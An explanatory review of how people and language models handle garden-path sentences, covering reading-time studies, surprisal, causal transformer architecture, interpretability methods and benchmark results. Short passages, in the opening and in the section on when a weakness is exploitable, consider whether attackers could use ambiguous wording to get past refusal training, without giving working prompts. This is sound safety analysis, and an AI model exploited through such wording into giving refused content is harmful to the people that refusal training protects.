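# Whether language models revise a first reading of ambiguous text, and what attackers gain when they do not

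## How people and language models read an ambiguous sentence

The beginning of a garden-path sentence suggests one structure, but its later words require another. A common example in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Most readers assume the man is hunting the deer, then reach "ran" and can't fit it into the sentence. The sentence is grammatical only if "the deer" is the subject of "ran" and "hunted" has no object.

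Since the late 2010s, researchers have run sentences like this through language models, programs that write by assigning a probability to every possible next word and choosing among them. They wanted to know whether a model also settles early on one reading, and whether later words change it. The answer matters for safety as well as linguistics, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal depends on how the model interprets the request. If a model keeps its first reading despite later evidence against it, someone might word a request to exploit that.

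### The hunted deer, word by word

"While" opens a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to come later. "The man hunted" gives the subordinate clause its subject and verb. The ambiguity starts at "hunted", because "hunt" can be used with an object (he hunted rabbits) or without one (he hunted all day). "The deer" fits as an object, and no comma separates it from the verb. But "ran" needs a subject, and the only candidate is "the deer". "Ran" is the disambiguating word because it makes the first reading impossible.

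To correct the first reading, a reader has to make the deer the subject of "ran" and stop treating it as the object of "hunted". A reader can easily make the first change without the second, and conclude that the man hunted the deer and the same deer ran into the woods. That scene makes sense, but it isn't what the sentence means.

Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, tracked the eye movements of 16 students to find when a misreading slowed them down. One sentence began "Since Jay always jogs a mile and a half seems like", where the distance first looks like what Jay jogs but turns out to be the subject of "seems". The students spent 102 milliseconds per letter, including rereading, on the two words that ruled out the first reading, compared with 63 at the same place in sentences where the first reading was correct. The slowdown began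 with the first fixation on those words, which averaged 301 milliseconds, compared with 236 for the fixation just before it. With a shorter ambiguous phrase ("a mile"), the effect was much weaker, and the increase in the first fixation was not statistically reliable. When the students looked back, they neither routinely returned to the start of the sentence nor retraced it step by step. Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers use the kind of error they have encountered to decide what to reread.

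Slow reading is a sign that a reader is having trouble, but it doesn't show what the reader finally takes the sentence to mean. To find out, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, followed garden-path sentences with questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" or "Did the man hunt the deer?". Participants answered questions about the main clause correctly about nine times in ten. For questions about the subordinate clause, the right answer was no, but in one experiment participants said yes 64.6% of the time. When a comma after the verb ruled out the misreading from the start, they still said yes 26.6% of the time. Participants were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

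Some "yes" answers could be reasonable guesses, since a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting that deer. The 26.6% rate with a comma roughly measures this guessing, but the rest needs another explanation. Christianson and colleagues also ran a test that left less room for guessing, using verbs like "dress". "Anna dressed" on its own means that Anna dressed herself, so "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" gives no reasonable basis for inferring that she dressed the baby. Participants still said that she had in 57.3% of cases without a comma, compared with 11.5% with one. The groups were small (16 students in this experiment), but the gap is very large and hard to explain except as an effect of the abandoned structure.

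Readers also gave more wrong answers when they held the wrong reading for longer. In "the steak that was brown and juicy", the noun comes early, so readers hold the wrong reading for several words before the rest of the sentence rules it out. They hold it more briefly with "the brown and juicy steak", where the noun comes late. The rate of wrong answers was 73.3% with the early noun and 50.8% with the late one.

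### One reading, several readings, or a rough one

Psycholinguists disagree about how readers process such sentences. Frazier and Rayner defended the garden-path theory, in which the reader builds a single structure, following simple preferences such as late closure (attaching each new word to the current phrase where possible), and reanalyses the sentence when a word does not fit. They argued against rival theories that holding two structures at once should slow reading while the sentence is still ambiguous. There seemed to be no such slowdown, since the students read every version of the ambiguous phrase at about the same speed on a first pass. They slowed down afterwards, mainly when the sentence turned out to have the less preferred structure. Frazier and Rayner conceded that a theory in which readers hold several structures could produce the same pattern if rejecting one structure took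 longer than rejecting another.

Later parallel theories make nearly the same assumption. In *Sentence Processing*, Wagers and Dillon (2025) describe the constraint-based view, in which readers keep several analyses active and rank them by how well each satisfies constraints such as how often the verb takes an object and how plausible the scene would be. On this view, the right analysis is already active but ranked near the bottom until "ran" changes the ranking. Boston (2011) found some support for this in the eye movements of people reading German. A model of memory retrieval predicted none of the eye-movement measures when it held one analysis at a time, and did much better as it held more.

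"Good-enough" accounts describe where readers stop repairing a misreading. Christianson and colleagues proposed that readers fix what is plainly broken, here the missing subject of "ran", and leave the rest alone once the sentence seems to make sense. They compared this with other lapses, such as when people are asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark and most readily answer "two", although it was Noah who took them. They rejected the idea that readers never reanalyse at all, because hardly anyone could then have answered the main-clause questions. They also doubted that readers reach the full correct structure and afterwards blend the two meanings. The two readings of the deer sentence would blend easily, because hunting a deer entails hunting something, but those of the baby sentence would not, because bathing a baby does not entail bathing oneself. Slattery, Sturt and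 colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, ran two eye-tracking experiments to find out which part of the process is incomplete, and attributed the misreadings to competition between the old structure and the new one.

These accounts have grown closer. Wagers and Dillon note that current reanalysis theories allow for chance in the reader's choices and for at least a little parallelism. They add that the two families of theories may describe one system at different levels. It is still unclear how readers with limited working memory could hold many analyses at once.

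### Surprisal

The parallel account has a mathematical form, which also supplies the most common measure in work on language models. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word that was certain has 0 bits.

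The linguist John Hale proposed in 2001 that a word is hard to process in proportion to its surprisal. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same quantity from the idea of ranked readings. Levy assumed that a listener keeps a probability for every complete structure that the words so far allow, and that a new word is difficult to the extent that it changes these probabilities. He measured the change by relative entropy, the sum over structures T of q(T) log (q(T)/p(T)), where p is the probability before the word and q the probability after it. A new word eliminates every structure that has some other word in that place. The relative odds of the remaining structures stay the same, so the probability of each grows by the same factor, 1/P(w), and the sum reduces to −log P(w), which is the word's surprisal.

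Some invented numbers make this concrete. At "the deer", let the object reading have a probability of 0.9 and the subject reading 0.1. Let "ran" be impossible on the object reading and have a probability of 0.2 on the subject reading. Then P(ran) is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is 5.6 bits. With a comma after "hunted", only the subject reading is left, P(ran) is 0.2, and the surprisal is 2.3 bits. The difference of 3.3 bits is the price of giving up the favoured reading. (It equals −log₂ 0.1.)

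Real models show a difference of this sort, but it is much smaller than the human one. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, compared model surprisal with the reading times of about 2,000 people. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset", the surprisal from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, rises by about 4 bits at "was", the word that rules out the first reading. In ordinary text, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so the model predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, whereas people slow down by more than 300.

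Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether the difference arises because models can consider more readings at once than people can. They used models that predict sentence structure along with words, and limited the number of structures considered at once to between one and a thousand. Lower limits generally produced larger garden-path effects, but these were still far smaller than in humans. The same was true when they removed every structure compatible with the correct reading, which forced the model into the wrong one. They take this as a reason to think that a separate process of reanalysis adds to human readers' difficulty, beyond the effect of surprisal.

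That conclusion may be premature. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences. Its surprisals captured the human slowdown on held-out sentences with different ambiguous verbs and disambiguating words, and predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before. A language model can therefore assign probabilities that account for the size of the slowdown. This doesn't show that people have such probabilities, because the model was trained to match the human slowdown. Yoshida and colleagues also ask what evidence could count against surprisal theory if it is always possible to fit a model that supports it.

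Surprisal measures how unexpected "ran" was when it appeared, so a high value is compatible with either a complete or a partial revision of the first reading afterwards.

### How a causal transformer reads the same sentence

Nearly all of today's well-known language models are causal transformers. Such a model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Every token starts as a list of numbers, which the model passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen in the smallest GPT-2 to eighty or more in large models. A token's list at a given layer is called its state at that layer.

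Each layer does two things to a state. Attention brings in information from other tokens: the model compares the current token's state with those of the tokens it may draw on, gives each a weight according to how well it matches, and adds in a weighted mixture of what they hold. A small network then processes the result. The word "causal" refers to a restriction on attention, namely that a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. In symbols, for the token at position t and layer l:

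state(t, l) = F(state(1, l−1), …, state(t, l−1))

The model's state for "deer", the sixth word, is computed at the first layer from words one to six, and at each later layer from the previous layer's states for those same words. "Ran", the seventh word, therefore cannot affect it. The states for "the deer" are numerically identical in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man really is hunting the deer. In practice the software stores what later tokens will need from these states and reuses it, but computing everything again would give the same numbers.

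The state of "ran", by contrast, can draw on both "hunted" and "the deer", so the layers above can work out that the deer is the one running. The same is true of "into", the full stop, and every word of a question that follows. If the question mentions the deer again, the model computes new states for that second "deer" using the whole sentence. A confused person can reread the sentence, and the nearest equivalent for a causal model is to process the same words again when they appear later in the text.

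Some older transformers let every token use the tokens both before and after it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) excludes these models because a model that can use the later word "ran" while it processes "the deer" is not reading incrementally.

### Three questions in one

"Does the model revise its reading?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ within one and the same model.

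For the reason just given, the old states cannot change in any causal transformer, regardless of its size or how much it is trained.

Whether later states encode the new reading depends on what the model has learned, and researchers have to measure it. A model could in principle assign "ran" a high surprisal and continue processing the text without ever representing the deer as the subject of "ran".

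Ding (2026) points out in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* that a model's later text can draw on its states for "the deer", on those for "ran into the woods", or on both, and that one cannot tell which from the architecture alone. This later text includes sentence completions as well as answers to questions. People who have just read a garden-path sentence tend to reuse the abandoned structure when they complete a new sentence, and Ding tested whether models do the same.

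For practical purposes, it seems best to say that a model has revised a reading when the old one no longer affects its output, and to treat the contents of its internal states as part of the explanation. States left over from the old reading do no harm if nothing uses them, and a corrected reading helps little if the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

### Looking inside

Researchers can get a model's answers and surprisals without looking inside it, if they have access to its probabilities. The remaining methods need its internal states, which in practice mostly limits them to models whose developers have published the weights.

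A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's states. To study whether a model reads "the deer" as an object or a subject, a researcher might collect the states for many noun phrases, label each phrase as one or the other, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the states contain the information, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Mueller warn that probes often pick up information that has no function in the model. Probes can also rely on a trivial cue, such as a comma. Ding guarded against this by training a probe on noun phrases with no comma before them and testing it on noun phrases that followed one.

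Activation patching tests whether particular internal states cause a model's behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the deer sentence with and without a comma, copies the states of "the deer" from the comma version into the other run, and lets the model recompute everything after that point. If the effect of the misreading disappears, it must have passed through those states. However, the copied states also carry other information, including traces of the comma. Ding therefore made the same swap in sentences with "slept" in place of "hunted", where no one could take the deer for an object, and subtracted the result. A patched run may also be a mixture the model would never produce by itself, in which case its behaviour may be a poor guide to normal operation.

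In attention knockout, researchers block chosen tokens from attending to certain earlier ones, without editing the tokens' states directly. This helps them trace how information moves through the model. Suppose a text gives a date and then corrects it, but the old date still influences the answer. If that influence persists when the answer can no longer attend to the original statement, it must have travelled through the words in between. A knockout can show that a route matters, but not what information it carried. If cutting a route changes nothing, the model may have used another one.

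A language model uses a fixed calculation to turn its last-layer state into next-word probabilities. The logit lens applies that calculation to the state at a middle layer, which shows which words the model would favour if processing stopped there. Repeating this at each layer gives a rough picture of when a prediction forms. However, the lens can only reveal information that bears on the next word. Middle layers may also hold information in a form that the final calculation cannot decode, so gibberish from the lens is weak evidence that the information is missing.

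Patchscopes use the model to describe an internal state in words. The researcher copies the state into a separate run on a different text that prompts a description, then reads what the model writes. The description can include information that no single next word would express, such as which sense of an ambiguous word the state carries. But the new text and the model's general knowledge also shape the description. As with a probe, a correct description shows that the information could be recovered, but not that the original run used it.

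### When a weakness is exploitable

If a model reads the deer sentence and reports that the man hunted the deer, it has made a mistake that benefits no one. A lingering reading is useful to an attacker only if three conditions hold.

The attacker must be able to trigger the effect through the input. Someone using a model over the internet controls little besides the text, so an effect that appears only when a researcher patches states or cuts attention does not qualify until ordinary text also produces it. People who have downloaded a model's weights can edit its states directly, but they have simpler ways to remove its refusals than using an ambiguous sentence.

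An attack must also work reliably. Many effects in this field are average shifts in probability over hundreds of sentences, and such a shift can be real yet leave almost every reply unchanged. But an attacker can usually try again, so a method that works one time in ten may be reliable enough if each attempt takes little effort and the method works on new requests rather than depending on a single lucky wording.

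Finally, the ambiguous request must yield something that the model would otherwise refuse to provide. The proper comparison is with the same request in plain words. If the model answers the plain version anyway, the ambiguity has added nothing. A reply too muddled to use also gains the attacker little, even if the model did not refuse.

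## Questions about garden-path sentences: which reading models report

The simplest way to learn a model's final reading of a sentence is to ask it the questions that Christianson and colleagues wrote for people, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?"

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, revealed 24 garden-path sentences piece by piece to four models. At five points in each sentence, they asked this kind of question and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". A model that revised its reading at "ran" should have begun to favour "no" there, but none of the four did. When the sentence had a comma after "hunted", Llama 2 did switch to "no" after the disambiguating word.

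These were small, old models, and some of their answers may have depended little on the sentence. All four correctly said yes when asked whether the deer ran into the woods, but a model that said yes to everything would also pass that test, and it would appear never to revise a reading. A blanket preference for "yes" shouldn't depend on punctuation, yet three of the four models rejected the misreading significantly more often when the comma was there, so the structure of the sentence had at least some influence on their answers.

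### Three explanations for a wrong answer

A reader who says that the man hunted the deer may have kept the first reading, but other explanations are possible. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested three explanations for this answer, which can all be true at once.

The first explanation is that readers attach "the deer" to "hunted" and never completely undo it. If so, they should do better when the clauses are reversed, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". This has the same content, but "the deer" never looks like the object of "hunted".

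The second explanation is that readers connect a verb with any noun in the sentence that would make a sensible object, wherever the noun appears. If so, replacing the deer with a child should reduce misreadings, because a child is an unlikely object of "hunt."

The third explanation is that readers may look for the verb's object, because hunting requires something to hunt. "Wash", like "dress", is complete without an object, so "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" should mislead fewer people.

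To test these predictions, Amouyal and colleagues assembled 228 sentences, partly from Christianson and colleagues' materials. They paired each sentence with each of two questions and showed each pair to ten people. Each participant saw only one test sentence, so nobody could get used to garden paths. The words appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, and participants could not go back. They had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The models received the whole sentence and the question together, after a few solved examples that contained no garden paths. A model's score was the average probability it gave to the right answer over eight versions of the prompt.

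People correctly answered 95.4% of the easy questions ("Did the deer run into the woods?") but only 37.0% of the critical ones ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 78% on the critical questions. The human answers supported all three explanations, and plausibility mattered most. With the clauses in garden-path order, people's accuracy was 13.3% when the noun was a likely object of the verb, as in the deer sentence, and 48.0% when it was an unlikely one. Many of the models showed similar patterns.

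Amouyal and colleagues found the models' errors surprising because a model has the entire sentence available when it answers. But it may still draw on the internal states it computed for "the deer" before it processed the rest of the sentence.

### What a wrong answer measures

The averages of 63% for people and 22% for o1-preview both include the reordered sentences, which have no garden path. Partly for that reason, they don't show how often people or the model kept the wrong reading.

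The scoring is also open to objection. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "not necessarily", but they followed earlier researchers in counting "yes" as wrong. A "yes" based on a reasonable guess therefore got the same mark as a "yes" based on an unrevised reading.

The reordered sentences let us estimate how much of the error comes from such guesses. Suppose 100 people read "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" and another 100 read the garden-path version. At the average rates for sentences of this type, about 80 people in the first group would answer wrongly, and about 87 in the second. The evidence for a lingering misreading is the difference between the groups, 6.5 percentage points, rather than all 87 wrong answers, and that difference was not quite statistically significant.

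The difference is much larger for verbs like "wash", for which Amouyal and colleagues consider "no" strictly correct. People got 63.7% of these questions right after the reordered sentence and 30.4% after the garden-path one. The table shows the same comparison for four OpenAI models, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| | "Hunt" type, garden path | "Hunt" type, reordered | Gap | "Wash" type, garden path | "Wash" type, reordered | Gap |
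|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.3 | 19.8 | 6.5 | 30.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.7 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 22.3 | 82.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 12.1 | −5.1 | 38.4 | 70.8 | 32.4 |
| o1-mini | 13.8 | 34.2 | 20.4 | 44.2 | 93.3 | 49.1 |
| o1-preview | 68.0 | 43.6 | −24.4 | 91.7 | 99.2 | 7.5 |

GPT-4 is the clearest case of a persistent misreading. It usually answered correctly that the boy had not washed the dog when the dog came first in the sentence, but usually got this wrong in the garden-path order. Most of o1-preview's errors must have another cause. It did worse on the "hunt" sentences when there was no garden path, perhaps because a deer already mentioned is an obvious candidate for what the man was hunting. It made few errors on the "wash" sentences in either order.

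The gap is also an imperfect measure, because accuracy that is already low on the reordered sentences can't fall much further. People lost 6.5 of a possible 19.8 points on the "hunt" sentences (a third) and 33.3 of 63.7 on the "wash" sentences (about half), so the two results are closer as proportions than as raw gaps. Reordering also changes which noun comes first, which may affect guesses about who did what. Adding a comma avoids that problem but gives the reader an extra cue to the structure.

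### Restating the sentence and drawing it

Amouyal and colleagues also gave the models two tasks without yes-or-no answers. In one, a model had to split the sentence into two simpler ones. The right result for the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A program checked that "deer" did not appear in the same sentence as "hunted".

Almost all the models scored above 90% on the reordered sentences, including the kind on which many of them had answered "yes" to the critical question. This suggests that the models had the grammar right and that their "yes" answers were often guesses about the scene. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can split a reordered sentence correctly by cutting it at "while". Every model did worse on garden-path sentences. The scoring objection is weaker here, since the task was to restate what the sentence conveys, and "The man hunted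 the deer" adds something the sentence doesn't convey.

For the other task, they had the image generator DALL-E 3 illustrate the sentences and sorted the pictures by hand. With verbs like "wash", 75.0% of the pictures for garden-path sentences showed the misreading, compared with 20.8% for reordered ones. With verbs like "hunt" and a plausible object, the figures were 80.0% and 75.6%. The pattern matches the answers to the questions and is similarly difficult to interpret, because it is hard to draw a hunter and a fleeing deer in one picture without suggesting that he is hunting it.

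Ding tested whether an old reading affects how a model completes later sentences, and the model's answers may also be a poor guide to that effect.

### Other kinds of garden path

The deer sentence is only one type of garden path. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, October 2025), a follow-up by the same authors, compared it with six other difficult structures. The study tested people and 31 models, and paired every difficult sentence with an easier version.

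Three of the structures are other kinds of garden path. In "The policeman saw the lights were off", "the lights" first looks like the object of "saw". "The complex houses married soldiers" begins as if it were about complicated houses, but "houses" is the verb. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", the chef seems to have hired someone, until "worked" shows that someone hired the chef.

The remaining three kinds are difficult for other reasons. One puts clauses inside other clauses ("The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat"), another uses several negatives ("No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"), and the third has two similar nouns that are easy to confuse.

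GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, correctly answered 93.7% of questions about these three structures but only 46.8% of those about garden paths. It ran at low reasoning effort, so it wrote relatively little intermediate text before answering. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires a reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They say this still needs testing.

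The easier versions call for some caution here as well. This table gives GPT-5's accuracy at low effort, in per cent.

| Garden path | Question | Garden-path version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | Did the man hunt the deer? | 32 | 27 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | Did the policeman see the lights? | 45 | 53 |
| The complex houses married soldiers | Are there complex houses? | 45 | 80 |
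| The chef hired last month worked overtime | Did the chef hire someone? | 65 | 98 |

GPT-5 averaged 64.5% on the easier versions, whose sentences had no garden path. So it answered about 35% of those questions incorrectly, compared with about 53% of the same questions when the sentence had a garden path. Roughly two thirds of its errors on the garden-path versions can therefore be explained without a lingering misreading. Some errors come from flawed questions. For example, a policeman who saw that the lights were off did, on an ordinary understanding, see the lights, but the scoring requires "no".

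The two versions differ by 33 points for the chef sentence and 35 points for the complex sentence. These sentences are much better evidence that GPT-5 sometimes kept its first reading, because it usually answered correctly when the wording was clear.

### What more reasoning changes

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which might let it correct an early choice. In the first study, asking models to reason step by step made no significant difference. In the follow-up, Amouyal and colleagues tested the open models with reasoning off and on. They could not switch off reasoning in OpenAI's models, so they compared low and high effort instead.

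The figures labeled "relative change" only make sense as percentage points. On the sentences with two similar nouns, for example, five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored 62, 68, 77, 87 and 91 without reasoning. Their listed changes are +38, +32, +23, +13 and +9, which bring each score to exactly 100.

| Change in percentage points | Deer | Lights | Complex | Chef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +55 | +47 | +36 | +29 |
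| o3 | +21 | +16 | +12 | +2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | +44 | +5 | +25 |
| Qwen3-8B | −27 | +17 | −19 | +23 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −35 | −28 | −51 | −34 |
| DeepSeek-7B | −30 | −29 | −26 | −17 |

(The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values set in training. DeepSeek-7B is a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own reasoning model.)

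GPT-5 improved on every sentence type, but its largest gain, 55 points on the deer type, is the weakest evidence that reasoning repairs a misreading. At low reasoning effort, it already did slightly better on the deer type than on the reordered version, so there was no measurable garden-path effect to remove. The gain more likely comes from a stricter standard, under which GPT-5 no longer answers "yes" just because the man may well have hunted the deer.

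The chef sentences are more informative. GPT-5's accuracy on them rose from 65% to 94%, so the gap between them and their easier versions fell from 33 points to at most 6, even if GPT-5 got every easier version right at high effort. Likewise, the gap for the complex fell from 35 points to at most 19. In these cases, extra reasoning seems to have removed errors that the garden path caused. It may not have removed all of them, because GPT-5 at high effort still did worse on the garden-path version of every type except the deer.

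A model that repeats the sentence in its reasoning gets something like a second reading, which may help it correct such errors. Amouyal and colleagues did not check the reasoning for signs of this.

The losses of the small models are harder to interpret. Without reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B scored 36% on the deer type in both orders, so it showed no garden-path effect. With reasoning, its score on the garden-path version fell to 1%. Part of that drop could come from how the score is calculated rather than from worse understanding. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.36 on every sentence scores 36%. If it reasons first and then gives its preferred answer with near certainty, it scores close to zero even though its preference has not changed. Amouyal and colleagues also used eight prompts without reasoning but only one with it, because of cost.

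GPT-5 is the newest model in the follow-up, and the only closed models in it are OpenAI's. Its scores are a poor basis for predicting how later models would do, especially since they depended so much on the amount of reasoning.

### A wrong answer that reasoning did not repair

Reasoning does not always correct a model's first choice. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on one question, which asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times.

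Jo tried five different sets of instructions, two of which stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway. With reasoning on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model still recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the instructions. Reasoning had seemed to help in an earlier round with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but many of those runs had hit the limit before the model reached an answer, so there was no recommendation to count.

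This looks like the opposite of what happened with GPT-5, but the tasks are different. In the car-wash question, the person says at the start that they want to wash the car, and the model fails to use the decisive fact this implies. The question has only one reading, so the model isn't holding on to an interpretation that later words have ruled out.

The models also differ. Jo tested one model of moderate size on one question. Qwen3-8B was also tested in the garden-path follow-up, where reasoning raised its scores on two types and lowered them on the other two, by between 17 and 27 points. Reasoning can evidently change its answers, but it doesn't reliably improve them.

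Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about internal states, to look for the choice inside the first. Given the states from just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 cases on unrelated texts. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, which suggests that reasoning occasionally overturned an early preference. However, the samples are very small, and the method is sensitive to how the question is asked. In a check where the recommendation was already visible in the text, the second model identified it in 11 of 16 runs when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but in only 2 of 16 when asked an open question about what the answer would be.

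Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the timing of such choices without a second model. They had Qwen3-4B work through simple arithmetic questions, such as whether a sum is even, and give its verdict at the end. At each token they calculated how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no":

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The researchers counted the model as settled from the first point at which it gave its eventual answer at least 88% probability relative to the alternative and after which it never switched. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer became visible. In eight runs, the model settled on a wrong answer about 19 tokens before it became visible. Because the researchers identified these points by looking back from the finished answer, the result doesn't show that the model could no longer have changed its answer.

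The same measurement could help explain GPT-5's improvement on garden-path sentences, because the accuracy figures are compatible with two explanations. If "yes" led at first and then lost its lead during the reasoning, the model would have revised its reading. If "no" led throughout, the extra effort must have helped it avoid the misreading.

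## Two readings at once inside small models

A model that wrongly answers that the man hunted the deer may have settled on that reading early and never formed another, or it may have had both readings available and answered from the wrong one. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internal states to tell which happened.

Hanna and Mueller did this with two small open models, Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2b (more than two billion). They found traces of both readings before the disambiguating word appeared, which is evidence against the idea that the models commit fully to one reading early on.

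Their sentences included the deer type ("After the politician signed the bill was ...") and the lights type ("The guitarist knew the song was ..."). They stopped each sentence just before "was" and compared the probabilities of two continuations. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma suggests that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes "the bill" the start of the main clause. Both models gave the comma, and so the garden-path reading, more probability. In the lights type, the alternative to "was" is a full stop, and both models gave more probability to "was", which fits the correct reading. People also find this type easier.

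Replacing "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, or "arrived", which cannot take one, moved the models' probabilities in the right direction. But even after "arrived", Pythia's preference for the comma only fell to about zero. Hanna and Mueller suggest this may be because such sentences look odd without a comma after the verb, as they would in ordinary writing.

### Splitting a state into features

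The individual numbers inside a model are hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Earlier researchers had found a single unit that responded to song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of such numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. For an original list x, it computes:

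f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and each entry of f is a feature. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that the reconstruction x̂ stays close to x while few features are active at once. This training tends to make each feature respond to one recognisable thing.

Each autoencoder for Pythia has 32,768 features, most of which have nothing to do with garden paths. To find the relevant ones, Hanna and Mueller estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the gap between the two next-word probabilities. Testing each feature directly would take too long, so they multiplied its activation by the slope of the gap with respect to that activation, averaged from zero to the activation's actual value. In Pythia, 65 features passed their threshold for the deer type and 155 for the lights type. The researchers labelled each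 one by hand after looking at the texts that activated it most.

Most features in the lower layers detect single words, while many in the upper layers respond to grammar. One is active at words that could end a subordinate clause, which is where the two readings of the politician sentence differ. The clause ends at "bill" on the garden-path reading and at "signed" on the other. Another feature marks the subjects of embedded clauses, such as "the song" in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". Others detect grammatical objects.

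Some of the influential features have no clear interpretation. Another, which detects the word "the", affected which reading the model preferred, even though "the" fits both readings equally well.

### Switching the preferred reading

A label such as "subject detector" is a guess based on examples, so Hanna and Mueller tested the labels by changing the features. In deer-type sentences, they turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off at the final noun, and moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun to the verb. Pythia then gave "was" more probability than the comma. In lights-type sentences, similar changes in the opposite direction made it favour the full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held in a larger collection of nearly 16,000 sentences.

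In Gemma, the switch worked for the deer type, but the result for the lights type is less convincing. The probability of a full stop rose from 0.0005% to 0.4%, while that of "was" fell to almost zero. The full stop was now more likely than "was", but Hanna and Mueller think other words had probably become more likely than either. The change may have disrupted the model's predictions as much as it changed the reading.

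### Signs of both readings

Hanna and Mueller checked the interpretable features in Pythia's upper layers and found that features for both the garden-path reading and its rival were active at the ambiguous noun. If Pythia considered only one reading, only the features for that reading should have been active. Average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 across the two readings and two sentence types, which is meaningful because a feature is inactive on almost all text. More than half of the features for each reading were active, so features for both readings must have been active together in at least some sentences.

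A probe gave similar results. It used the states of the verb and the final noun to estimate how likely the noun was to depend on the verb, as an object does. For the deer type, it rated the object reading as more likely, and for the lights type, it rated no such relation as more likely. It gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly.

The probe is the weaker evidence because it gave both readings some probability even when the verb allowed only one, so part of the apparent ambiguity comes from the probe's own uncertainty. But it seems to rely on much the same information as the model. When Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that most influenced the probe, they recovered 35% to 45% of the features they had already found in two of the upper layers, whereas chance would give almost none.

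The features and the probe show that the model contains information about both readings, but not that it detects the ambiguity or has any process for choosing between them. Hanna and Mueller leave that open.

### Different features for the follow-up question

The next test gave the models complete sentences and the kind of question Christianson and colleagues had asked people. Each sentence came with one question whose right answer was yes and one whose right answer was no. Pythia scored exactly 50%, because it tended to give the same answer every time. Gemma scored 83.3% on the lights type and 70.9% on the deer type, so the rest of the analysis used Gemma alone.

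Gemma may have misread many sentences of the deer type even though it scored 70.9% on them. If it got every "yes" question right, it answered only about 42% of the "no" questions correctly, which are the ones that test for the abandoned reading.

Hanna and Mueller defined two ways a model could recover. In repair, it would select among the subject and object features it had already computed. In reanalysis, it would ignore those features and compute new grammatical ones after the disambiguating word. Hanna and Mueller then searched for the features that pushed Gemma towards "yes" or "no" and compared them with the features that had determined the next word.

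Features that appeared in both lists made up 0% of the combined list for the lights type and 0.2% for the deer type. Many of the strongest features in the question task simply promoted "yes" or "no", and those for "yes" often responded to phrases such as "Certainly" or "Of course". The strongest features were not new grammatical ones. Hanna and Mueller concluded that Gemma had done neither repair nor reanalysis in the human sense, though its behaviour was closer to reanalysis because it did not reuse the old features.

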